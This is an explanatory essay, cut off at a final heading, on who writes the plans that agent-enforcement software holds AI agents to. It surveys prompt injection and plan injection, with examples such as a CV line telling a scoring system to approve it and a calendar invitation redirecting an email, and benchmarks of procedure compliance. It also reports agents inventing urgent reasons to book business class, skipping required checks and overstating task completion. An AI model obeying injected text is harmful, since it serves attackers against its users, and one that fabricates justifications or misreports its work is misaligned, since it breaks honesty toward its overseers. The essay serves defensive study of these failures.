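# Who writes the plan an AI agent is held to, and whether that author can be trusted

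## What a plan is, and what it means to hold an agent to one

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. It can search a mailbox, read a file, book a flight or send an email, and it usually makes several such calls in a row to finish a task. People who use agents often want to limit what they do along the way. One method is to hold the agent to a plan, meaning a set of permitted steps in a permitted order. The people and models that might write the plan differ in what they know and in how far anyone should trust them. A company can write a single plan for all the agents it deploys, and a user can write one for a single errand. Often the agent's own model writes the plan, and sometimes an outsider changes it afterwards.

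### How an agent chooses its next step

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work on a person's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. The model receives the user's request and produces a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values (arguments) to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reads the request again, along with every call and result so far, and produces the next call. In the version described in *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on defending agents, the loop ends when the model's output contains no further call.

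*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many appointments they have today. The model selects the calendar tool, passes the date as an argument, and uses the returned entries to answer. Nobody decided in advance that one call would be enough. If the calendar had returned an error, the model could have tried something else. This flexibility is the main reason for using an agent instead of a script.

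The same flexibility gives anyone who can write something the agent will read a chance to influence what it does, because each result affects the choice of the next call. Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or other content that the model wrongly obeys as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that such text can change which tool the model picks or the arguments it supplies. It can also change how the model interprets earlier results.

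In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why prompt injection is hard to remove. In one example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it. Unlike a database, which can keep commands and data apart, a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises developers to limit what the system can do, using safeguards that are not language models.

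Models have become much harder to fool since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 of the company's browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These results weaken the case for outside constraints but don't remove it, because an attacker can make many more than 15 attempts through a busy mailbox. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares agents to customer service staff. A company expects customers to mislead its staff now and then, so it uses software to cap the refunds they can give.

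Stopping agents from taking any direction from what they read would prevent a good deal of useful work. An agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, may find that the issue depends on a second one and sensibly summarise both. Even a tool's documentation contains instructions for the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such direction from an attack by the source of the new instruction and how far it changes the task, but an agent often has poor information about the source.

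### Advisory plans and enforced plans

The simplest plan is a list of calls, but many plans also branch. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for planning and checking an agent's work, gives a plan for cancelling an airline reservation: look up the booking, check that the passenger has not already flown any of it, work out how long ago they booked, then cancel if that was within 24 hours and otherwise stop. A company manual can be looser still. In the travel manual that *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running example, the agent must check the distance before booking anything and may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, but it has some freedom about the rest.

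Whether a plan is a list, a flowchart or a manual, it divides the possible sequences of tool calls into those the agent may carry out and those it may not. For most purposes, we can treat the plan as the set of permitted sequences. Each step includes the arguments passed to the tool, so emailing a colleague and emailing a stranger are different steps.

An advisory plan is text that the model reads and can depart from. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes the files in which users write standing instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". The model follows longer files less well, and if two instructions conflict it may pick one arbitrarily. Departures can also be dishonest. In tests with the travel manual, Anand and colleagues often found agents trying to book business class by citing an urgent reason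 they had made up.

A plan is enforced when software outside the model checks each call before it runs and refuses any call the plan does not allow at that point. The software has to keep track of earlier calls because, for example, the plan may allow a booking only after the distance check. *Agentao* (2026), a paper on a software layer that runs agents, describes a third option besides allowing or denying a call, which is to ask a person.

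Soteria can use the same plan in either way. In guided mode, the model receives a flowchart of the remaining steps but may call any tool, subject to a separate check against the airline's rules. In strict mode, only the calls in the plan can run. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks to cancel one reservation and look up another, and the model tries the lookup just before the cancellation. Guided mode allows the lookup because it changes nothing and breaks no rule. Strict mode blocks it because the plan at that point contains only the cancellation.

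They also measured how much a plan achieves when nothing enforces it, using 50 airline customer-service tasks. Agents running on GPT-5.4-mini broke the airline's rules 13 times, and agents running on Gemini 3 Flash broke them 27 times. When an automated verifier checked each plan against the rules before the agent started, the counts fell only to 10 and 24, because some plans never passed and the model could still depart from the ones that did. Violations fell to zero when the researchers also had software check every call against the rules and added a library of ready-made sub-plans.

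A count of zero is roughly what one should expect, because the check blocks exactly the things being counted. The completion figures are more informative. Agents still finished 60% and 62% of the tasks, no worse than before, so refusing calls did not leave them stuck. The plan probably helped, because it showed the model another way to proceed after a refusal. Anand and colleagues found that agents without such guidance would often repeat the refused call over and over. But these figures are for guided mode, where the software enforces the rules and the plan remains advice, so they are little help in predicting how strict mode would have done.

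### Who the author is

The deployer is the company or person that configures an agent and sets it to work. Deployers know their own procedures and can write them down once for every task, but they don't know what a user will request. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a phone app, whose developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent has no such fixed purpose. If a user asks it to comment on GitLab issue 745, the tightest sensible policy lets it do nothing on the site except open that issue and write in the comment box. No deployer could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, and by then the agent may have read text from strangers.

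Users know what they want but tend not to state it in full, and few would write a list of permitted calls for every task. The agent's own model can produce such a list in moments. The worry is that the model is also the component most likely to make mistakes or be manipulated. Some designs therefore have it fix the whole plan before it reads any untrusted content, an approach called plan-then-execute. An attacker may also tamper with a plan that someone else wrote, which is known as plan injection. Strict enforcement doesn't prevent this and may make it worse, because the software will then hold the agent to the attacker's steps.

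A plan often has several authors. The policy in *Agentao* combines built-in safety checks, restrictions for the particular run, rules from the user or the host application, and defaults for each tool. It matters which of these takes precedence, and the design prevents a broad permission from cancelling a restriction meant for one task.

Here, a plan's author is the party that makes it binding, which may not be the party that wrote the text. In Claude Code's plan mode, which Anthropic describes in its guide to permission modes, the model explores the project and drafts a plan, but normally cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can also rewrite the draft or send it back. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes much the same arrangement in another coding agent. In both cases, a user who approves the plan is its author, even if the model wrote all of the text.

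In Claude Code, approving a plan moves the session into a different permission mode, where either a second model reviews the agent's actions or the user approves each edit. The second model looks for actions that go beyond the user's request or seem to come from hostile content, rather than checking them against the approved steps. The plan has a human author by this point, but it is still closer to advice than to an enforced plan.

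In Soteria, by contrast, a model drafts the formal rules and people validate them. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three sets of test tasks, and they still had to correct some rules later. A model then drafts a plan for each task, and the verifier accepts or rejects it. In strict mode, only fully verified plans can run. The deployer is therefore the plan's author only indirectly, by setting the rules that software applies to plans people might never read.

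### When a plan is too rigid or too permissive

Some notation makes it easier to compare plans by different authors:

- P is the set of step sequences that the plan permits.
- G is the set of sequences that do the task acceptably in the situation that arises.
- H is the set of sequences that do harm.

A plan is too rigid if it allows no way to complete the task, and too permissive if it allows something harmful. The author decides what the plan allows when writing it, but which actions would complete the task or cause harm depends on what the agent then encounters. A plan can therefore become too rigid or too permissive without anyone changing it.

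The definition of G depends heavily on what "acceptably" means. On 43 long tasks with files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 without any enforcement completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. Under Soteria it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. One of those rules required the agent to read a file back after writing it. If a correctly written file is acceptable without that check, enforcement prevented a good deal of useful work. If it is not, enforcement was a clear gain. The plan's author will often have to decide which is true.

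For a worked example, take a request from Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. A user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls:

1. `calendar.read(today)`
2. `email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")`

The blank is the body of the email, which the model fills in after reading the calendar. Ordinarily, P contains the sequence that sends John an accurate schedule, and no permitted call can send the schedule elsewhere, even if someone has planted an instruction to do so in a calendar entry.

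Now suppose John's address has changed and the old one no longer works. Every sequence in G ends with an email to the new address, but the agent can't find that address without searching the contacts, which the plan does not allow. P contains nothing from G, so the plan is too rigid. The agent can only email the old address or give up. If the company has given the old address to a new employee, the plan is also too permissive, because the email it allows would deliver the boss's copy of the schedule to the wrong person.

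An author who foresees this might leave the recipient blank as well. P then includes an email to the new address, so the plan is no longer too rigid, although the agent may not know the address. But P also includes an email to anybody else, which makes the plan too permissive. An outsider who can get an invitation into the calendar can use it to ask for the schedule, and if the model obeys, the plan will not stop the email.

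A better repair is to allow a search of the contacts for John Doe and require that the recipient be the address it returns. The plan then works with a new address and still excludes strangers, provided that they cannot edit the contacts. Soteria can express roughly this kind of rule. For example, one of its airline rules requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the reservation.

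Even the original plan is not completely safe by this standard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an injection in the calendar could still let an attacker change the body of the email at will. John might receive a false meeting time, or a link to a malicious page, from an address he trusts. Strictly speaking, P already contains at least one sequence from H, and the same will be true of almost any plan that lets a model write free text. Such plans are still useful, because a misleading email to one known person is usually a smaller problem than a schedule that can go to anyone. It therefore matters which harmful sequences remain and how easily someone could cause them.

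The yardstick describes the plan, but an agent can behave better or worse than its plan. A careful model may never take a harmful step that a loose plan permits, and an agent may ignore a well-judged plan that is only advisory. Experiments mostly measure behaviour. They report the task completion rate, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes correctly (many papers call it "utility"), and the attack success rate, which is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. A low completion rate might mean that the plan was too rigid or that the tasks were too hard for the model. A low attack success rate under a plan is weak evidence for the plan unless attacks succeed noticeably more often against the same model without it.

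## Procedures written by the company that deploys the agent

Companies used written procedures long before they used agents. A standard operating procedure, or SOP, sets out the steps staff take to handle a particular request, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account. When a company gives some of that work to an agent, it can give the agent the same document. The company is then both the plan's drafter and its author.

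*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) describes a procedure from the online retailer Flipkart for sellers who ask why the site has blocked one of their listings. The agent checks the seller's status and stops with a message if the seller is still signing up. Otherwise it asks for the listing's ID and looks up the listing. If the site has blocked it, the agent finds out why, then either explains the block or opens a ticket to reactivate the listing. The procedure is about two dozen lines of indented text. A model reads them at each turn and picks the next step, so the plan is purely advisory.

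In 220 synthetic conversations covering three such procedures, GPT-4o-mini picked the right step 97.8% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 did so 56.5% of the time. The conversations averaged five or six steps, so GPT-4o-mini could still make a mistake in as many as one conversation in eight.

Many business procedures are longer and less tidy. Two sets of tests from different teams, SOPBench and SOP-Bench, measure how well agents handle such procedures. The tests differ in whether an agent can pass without following the procedure.

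### SOPBench

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in seven simulated customer-service settings, including a bank, a library, a healthcare provider and a motor-vehicle office, with 167 tools between them. The researchers, not a company, designed the rules by hand, and they used language models to generate the individual test cases. They published a first version in March 2025 as *AgentOrca*, with five settings and 663 tasks.

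The agent gets every rule in English, and the grading software gets the same rule as code. Some services have one condition and others combine several. To schedule a driving test, for instance, the agent must confirm that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. Users can prove their identity with either a password or a social security number. Sometimes the order matters. Before renewing a vehicle's insurance, the agent must confirm first that the user has a registered vehicle, then that the vehicle is currently insured. Checks can have their own conditions, so a single request may need a chain of earlier calls.

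The test cases vary which conditions hold. If they all hold, the agent should provide the service, and otherwise it should refuse. A run passes only if it meets all of these requirements:

- The agent never provides a service when the code finds that its conditions have failed.
- The database ends in the same state as it does when the code handles the request.
- The agent makes the required checks before providing the service, in an order that the procedure allows.

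Under the last requirement, an agent fails if it gets the right result by a lucky guess. For example, an agent that books a driving test for a 20-year-old without looking up their age fails, even if it leaves the right records.

GPT-4o passed 69% of the 663 tasks in the first version, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 49% and Llama 3.1 70B at 31%. OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, passed 92% of the healthcare tasks, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues didn't test o1 in the other settings because of the cost. Scores fell when the conditions were more complex or the simulated user tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule.

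These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones on a later release with 830 tasks. On 125 of the bank tasks, the best of the 18 official results was 82.4%, shared by GPT-4o and two other models. Under slightly different test conditions, Qwen3.7-Plus passed 85.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model, passed 70.4%. Typical failures were skipped checks, premature actions and wrong refusals. These pass rates are less impressive than they look, because 86 of the 125 tasks call for a refusal, so an agent that refused everybody would make the right decision 69% of the time.

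DeepSeek-V4-Flash's pass rate depended heavily on how the procedure was presented. Yu, Yin and colleagues translated the English rules into something like a computer program, which pairs each condition with the tool calls that verify it and keeps the structure of alternatives and sequences, some of which the English version loses. This raised the pass rate from 70.4% to 86.4%. They then added software that tracks the agent's place in the program and shows it only the current part, and the rate reached 92.8%, with every refusal correct. The same software lowered the pass rates of weaker models. GPT-4o-mini fell from 75.2% with the full program to 48.8%. A company that sees poor compliance may therefore have sound rules but present them in a way that doesn't suit that model.

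### SOP-Bench

The other benchmark, *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), was built by a team who mostly work at Amazon. Its current version has 2,411 tasks and 122 tools across 12 business domains, including patient intake, aircraft inspection, classifying dangerous goods and vetting business customers.

The 2026 paper and its first version (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) give different accounts of who wrote these procedures. According to the 2026 paper, business experts drafted them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refined the drafts, and the experts checked the results. According to the first version, Claude generated each procedure from a one-line task and a short outline, and people reviewed the output. The ten procedures common to both versions have exactly the same token counts, so they are probably the same texts. In both accounts, a model helped write every procedure, and none is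 a document exactly as a company uses it.

The team did try to reproduce the mess of real documents by adding irrelevant detail, vague instructions and tools that look useful but aren't. One real document they drew on was a patient-registration procedure from the University of North Texas Health Science Center. It has staff verify a patient's insurance in two separate steps without explaining how to do it or why once is not enough, though an experienced receptionist would probably know. *SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, starts from real business data and has 397 test cases from 23 procedures, but it has no tools for an agent to call, as Nandi and colleagues point out.

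SOP-Bench grades only the final output. The agent reads the procedure, calls mock tools that return stored results, and gives an answer, such as a hazard class, that must match the correct one. Nandi and colleagues record the calls but leave scoring them to future work.

Claude 4 Opus did best of the 11 models, averaging 72.4% across the procedures when it wrote out its reasoning between tool calls (known as ReAct). GPT-OSS-120B came last with 48.4%. At least one model got every patient-intake task right, but none scored above 58% on vetting business customers. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, is about a year old and did slightly worse than Claude 4 Opus. The 2025 version had reported averages of 27% for agents that simply call tools and 48% for ReAct agents.

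In that first version, agents picked a wrong tool nearly every time when a procedure came with far more tools than it needed. In the newer tests, Nandi and colleagues cut the tools for a video-annotation procedure from 26 to the 6 it needs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 20.8% to 37%. Agents also judged their own work poorly. Using ReAct, Claude 4 Opus marked essentially all the business-vetting tasks as complete, although it got more than two thirds of them wrong.

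### How a correct result can hide a skipped step

Grading only an agent's answer can miss skipped steps, because many steps in a company's procedure are safeguards that change nothing in the ordinary case. An agent that skips the identity check and serves the real customer leaves the same account records as an agent that made the check. Skipping the check matters when an impostor calls, and a test set made up mostly of honest customers will rarely include such a call.

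Other steps exist for the customer's benefit and may leave no mark on the final records. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that file identical disputes over an unauthorised bank transaction. Under US rules, a bank that wants written confirmation of a dispute reported orally must tell the customer so at the time and give the address. Only one agent does this, so the other agent's customer doesn't know that the bank is waiting for a letter.

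CXBench has 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. Yu, Zhang and colleagues turned the regulations into 53 rules that specify what evidence to look for in the record of each conversation. Software checks things like the order of events, and a language model judges the wording, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise. A run has to pass both kinds of check, and the grader scores the final state separately.

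Seven models produced 840 runs, of which 69.3% reached the right final state and only 13.8% also met the process requirements. So four out of five runs that an outcome-only test would accept had broken at least one rule. The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs reached the right final state but only 5.7% also met the process requirements. The best model overall, GLM-5.1, did both in 21.7% of its runs, just ahead of GPT-5.4. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, these models are newer than those in the original SOPBench and SOP-Bench tests, though stronger ones exist.

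Strict marking explains some of the gap, because one failed item, however minor, fails the whole run. The result also depends heavily on the language model used as a judge, since no other check caught 329 of the 466 hidden failures. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 95% of the failures the judge reported, which suggests it was not too harsh, although Yu, Zhang and colleagues had used the same runs to refine it. A more lenient grader would probably give a noticeably smaller figure, but outcome scores would still be a poor guide to compliance unless the grader were very lenient.

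Some other evaluations now score task completion and adherence to the workflow separately. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) has a judge model give both scores and instructs it not to let a high score on one raise the other. But *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on "corrupt success", describes most existing agent evaluations as still focused on outcomes.

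### Enforcing the order of calls with Agent-C

If models skip steps that their instructions require, a company can use software to enforce them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls.

The company writes its rules in a small formal language. The most useful form is a "before" rule, which names a tool P, another tool Q that the agent must have called earlier, and conditions that connect the two calls. If T(t) is the tool that the agent calls at step t, the rule is:

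∀t: [T(t) = P and A] ⇒ ∃s < t: [T(s) = Q and B]

One form of rule requires the agent to make a call to Q that meets condition B before it calls P in circumstances A. Other forms require a later call, such as closing a file after opening it, or forbid particular arguments altogether.

One of the test policies requires a shop's agent to confirm who the customer is before doing anything else. Under the rule that Kamath and colleagues print for this, the agent must call `find_user_id_by_email` before it calls `get_order_details` for any order. The rule also requires that the lookup found a user, that the order exists, and that this user owns it. The history of calls may not show who owns an order, so Agent-C reads this from the shop's database, using functions that the tools' developers supply.

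Agent-C records each call with its arguments, its result and the relevant facts from the database. When the model proposes a new call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to this record. It then uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, to check whether the longer record can still satisfy every rule. Suppose Sofia asks about order 1001, which is hers, and mistypes her email address the first time. She then asks about order 1002, which belongs to someone else.

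| Proposed call | What the record contains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order_details(1001)` | No lookup | Refused |
| `find_user_id_by_email("sofa@example.com")` | No lookup, but this call needs none | Runs and finds no user |
| `get_order_details(1001)` | A failed lookup | Refused |
| `find_user_id_by_email("sofia@example.com")` | A failed lookup | Runs and returns Sofia's user ID |
| `get_order_details(1001)` | A successful lookup of the order's owner | Runs |
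| `get_order_details(1002)` | A successful lookup, but of the wrong person | Refused |

The same call for order 1001 appears three times and succeeds only on the third.

The solver checks whether the record can still satisfy the rules, which matters when a rule requires a later step. For example, opening a file does not break a rule that the agent must close it, because the agent can still do so. If the model tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the run with an error status.

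Agent-C never runs a forbidden call, but what it does after refusing one depends on how much access it has to the model. With an open-weight model, it deletes the call from the model's output and resumes generation from just before it, with a penalty that makes the same call less likely. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C discards the output and prompts the model again. After a set number of failed attempts, it gives the model an error message with the possible reasons and lets it continue.

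Yu, Yin and colleagues argue against blocking calls like this. They point out that customers change their minds and that evidence can arrive in several valid orders, so a rigid program may block a good action with no way to recover. Their own software lets every call run and flags the irregular ones. That seems fine when someone can repair the omission afterwards, but it doesn't help much once an agent has read out a customer's order history to a stranger. Their objection is also weaker against "before" rules than against a full script. Sofia's agent can do anything else before or after the lookup, as long as the lookup comes before the order details.

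### What enforcement did to compliance and completion

Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with agents that were given the same policies only in the prompt. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. They counted a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy.

| Model and setting | Obeyed policy, instructions only | Obeyed policy, Agent-C | Completed task, instructions only | Completed task, Agent-C |
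|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The perfect compliance is built in, like Soteria's count of zero violations, so the completion figures matter more. Completion roughly doubled for Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model, and rose slightly for the two commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, the gain is less than one task in 50, which is too small to mean much. Some of the improvement comes from counting a task as a failure if the agent breaks a rule to finish it. Even so, the models must often have gone back to do a missed step after a refusal.

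The smaller Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the shop tasks when Agent-C handled refusals by resuming from just before the bad call, and 36.5% when it prompted the model again from the start. Compliance was 100% both ways. Enforcement also slowed ordinary tasks, which with Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without it. Using a second language model, DynaGuard, as the monitor gave worse compliance, completion and speed than Agent-C. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B obeyed the shop's policy in 77% of conversations, completed under 10% of the tasks, and took slightly longer.

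The researchers also wrote 17 conversations for each setting in which the user wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. With instructions alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user wanted in 5 of the 17 shop conversations, and GPT-5 did so in about 4% of runs. Under Agent-C, neither model ever did. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may well follow instructions better, but the CXBench results make it unlikely that the problem has gone away.

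Rules about tool calls can control only what the agent does through tool calls. In CXBench, only the language-model judge caught most of the hidden failures, and many of its criteria concern what the agent tells the customer. Kamath and colleagues faced a version of this problem with policies that require the customer's explicit approval. They gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, which only records that the customer has agreed. Software can then require this call before an action such as a cancellation. But nothing in the published description stops the model from making the call without asking the customer. CXBench's default mode handles approval more robustly, because the agent can only prepare a draft, which the surrounding software submits after the simulated customer confirms the details.

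### What the company has to get right

Enforcement is only as good as the rules, so someone first has to translate the company's policy accurately. The printed examples from Agent-C show how easily a translation can depart from the policy. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode, but the example rule for order details recognises only the email lookup. If a company enforced that rule as printed, a customer who had forgotten which email address they used couldn't get their order details. The formal language has an "or", so the rule is easy to fix once somebody notices the error.

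The formal condition for refunds errs in the other direction, by allowing too much. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The condition checks whether the payment method's identifier contains the text "gift_card", but not whose card it is, so a refund to a stranger's gift card would go through unless another safeguard blocked it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also drafted rules from the written policy, and in one test these did as well as the hand-written ones. But that test used only the ordinary shop tasks, where few customers are likely to try to send a refund to someone else's card.

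An accurate translation can still enforce a bad policy. Trusting the company as author requires believing that it foresaw the cases that matter, revises the procedure when the law or its own systems change, and has interests that don't conflict too badly with the customer's. The benchmarks provide limited evidence on these points because they mostly treat the written procedure as the definition of correct behaviour.

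Gaps in the procedure are the hardest to see. For example, the shop's identity check establishes only that the caller knows the email address of the order's owner. An agent that gives order details to an ex-partner who knows the address has followed the policy. The Agent-C tests could not count this as harm, because Kamath and colleagues define harm as completing a harmful task while breaking the policy. An agent that fully complies therefore always gets a harm score of zero. SOPBench has the same limitation, since its verdicts come from code that implements the procedure under test.

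A benchmark can find a step missing from a company's procedure if it has a standard from outside the company. CXBench comes closest to this because its rules derive from regulations. A bank could run the same checks on conversations that follow its own manual and learn that the manual leaves out a notice the law requires. This would work only for requirements that somebody had already extracted from the law, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues say that passing their checks does not establish legal compliance.

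Procedures that contradict themselves or ask for the impossible are easier to catch. *MANTRA* (2026), a system that has produced 285 compliance tests in six domains, automatically finds and repairs inconsistencies before it accepts a test. Failure by every model is another clue that a task may be impossible. Nine of SOPBench's bank tasks had no passes in the official results, and Yu, Yin and colleagues confirmed faults in the simulated bank behind two of the three services involved. But universal failure isn't proof, since two tasks from other settings that every model had failed turned out to be possible.

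A company could look for similar signs in its own records. The judge in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* can mark that the agent correctly passed a conversation to a person, or correctly told the customer that the scenario had no path to a resolution. If conversations under one procedure keep getting these verdicts, the procedure is probably too rigid for the requests customers make.

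None of these benchmarks is designed to detect that a procedure has gone out of date. A test written alongside a procedure goes out of date with it, so an agent that applies last year's refund limit will still pass. Yu, Zhang and colleagues recommend updating their rules and tasks as regulations change. Someone has to notice the change first, and an agent that always follows its instructions will not draw attention to it by improvising, as an employee might.

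When the company's interests conflict with the customer's, the benchmarks tend to score siding with the company as good behaviour. In one of the Agent-C examples, a customer, Mia, returns an order she paid for by credit card and asks for the refund to go to her PayPal account, without giving a reason. Kamath and colleagues describe her as a malicious user trying to divert a refund, and shops have good reason to worry about that kind of fraud. But in the script both payment methods are hers, and a customer who had closed the credit card account would make the same request. The benchmark counts a refusal as correct in either case. Similarly, SOPBench treats a user who argues with a rule as a test of the agent's firmness, even though some people who argue with a company's rules are right. CXBench protects customers a little more, because some of its rules exist for their benefit, but a lawful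 procedure that serves them badly would still pass. Under Agent-C, Mia's agent refused the PayPal refund and passed her to a human colleague, who could at least ask what had happened to the card.

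## Plans written into the prompts of coding agents

A coding agent usually comes with a plan already in its prompt. The plan's authors are the developers of the software that runs the model, and a company that adopts the agent may never read it. SWE-agent, a widely used open-source program of this kind, gives a language model access to a software project and a report of a bug to fix. Its prompt sets out four phases:

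- Navigate: find and read the files that the bug report concerns.
- Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
- Validate: run that test again and write further ones to check the fix.

OpenHands and Trae Agent, two similar programs, use much the same plan as SWE-agent. The plan is purely advisory, like Flipkart's procedure for blocked listings. Nothing in SWE-agent stops the model from editing the code before reading it.

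Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, tested how closely models follow this plan and what happens when someone changes it. They analysed 16,991 runs of SWE-agent with four models and eight versions of the plan. Most of the runs used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A bug counts as solved if the patched code passes a set of tests.

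The four models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a compact coding model. None was among the strongest of 2026. DeepSeek-V3 solved 191 of the 500 bugs with the standard plan. Claude Opus 4.5, itself about a year old, solved 372 with a simpler relative of SWE-agent, in runs analysed in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026).

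### Measuring compliance

Liu and colleagues used software to label each action in a run with a phase, or as something outside the plan. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of phases in Φ, and S the set of phases that occur in the run. Each run then gets three scores:

- Coverage is |Φ ∩ S| / m, the share of planned phases that occur at all.
- Order is L / m, where L is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences come in the planned order.
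- Fidelity is m / |Φ ∪ S|, which falls below 1 if the agent does kinds of things the plan doesn't mention.

The overall score is their geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

In one of the paper's examples, the agent spends steps 1 to 4 on a reproduction test and steps 5 to 7 reading the code. It first patches the code at step 8 and first validates the patch at step 10. Listed in the plan's order, the four phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence in that list is 1, 8, 10, so L is 3 and the order score is 3/4. The agent did everything in the plan and nothing else, so the other two scores are 1 and the total is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91. That is a high score for an agent that failed to fix the bug and began testing before it had looked at the code.

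In another example, the agent reads the code, patches it and submits the patch without any tests. Its coverage is 2/4. Its order score is also 2/4, even though it did those two phases in the right order, because the formula still divides by four. A skipped phase therefore lowers both scores, and the total is about 0.63.

Similar totals can also come from very different behaviour. When the plan left out reproduction, DeepSeek-V3 and Devstral-small had totals of 0.77 and 0.80 on the bugs they solved. DeepSeek-V3 covered only 67% of the planned phases but did almost nothing outside the plan (fidelity 0.98), while Devstral-small covered all of them and did a great deal outside it (fidelity 0.53).

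### Results with the standard plan and with altered plans

With the standard plan, Devstral-small usually went through all four phases in order but added many actions. GPT-5 mini also added actions, and it often skipped reproduction when the bug was easy. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan (fidelity 0.99), but it often omitted phases or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Many of the actions that GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small added were runs of the project's existing tests, which is good practice, so a lower fidelity score does not always mean worse work.

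Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032) followed the plan more closely in runs that solved the bug than in runs that didn't. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely in runs that failed, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.285).

Liu and colleagues then altered the plan in seven ways.

| Change to the plan | Effect on behaviour | Effect on bugs solved |
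|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept most of the standard workflow; the DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched | Fewer for all four models, with a large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction left out | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs | Fewer for all four |
| Validation left out | Agents still validated some patches | A large drop for GPT-5 mini and a slight one for DeepSeek-V3 |
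| Existing tests added at the start and end | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran such tests | Little benefit, and some harm to models without the habit |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Little change | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first | Moderately fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more; the others stayed about the same | More for all four |

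Small differences between these versions mean very little, because the same model often gets a different result when it runs the same plan again. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, and Devstral-small's results were inconsistent on 192 of the 500 bugs. DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 bugs with the reordered plan, up from 191, but its success rate on the bugs where its results had been consistent fell from 38.3% to 38%. Reminders still helped on the consistent bugs.

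### Why a poor plan did worse than none

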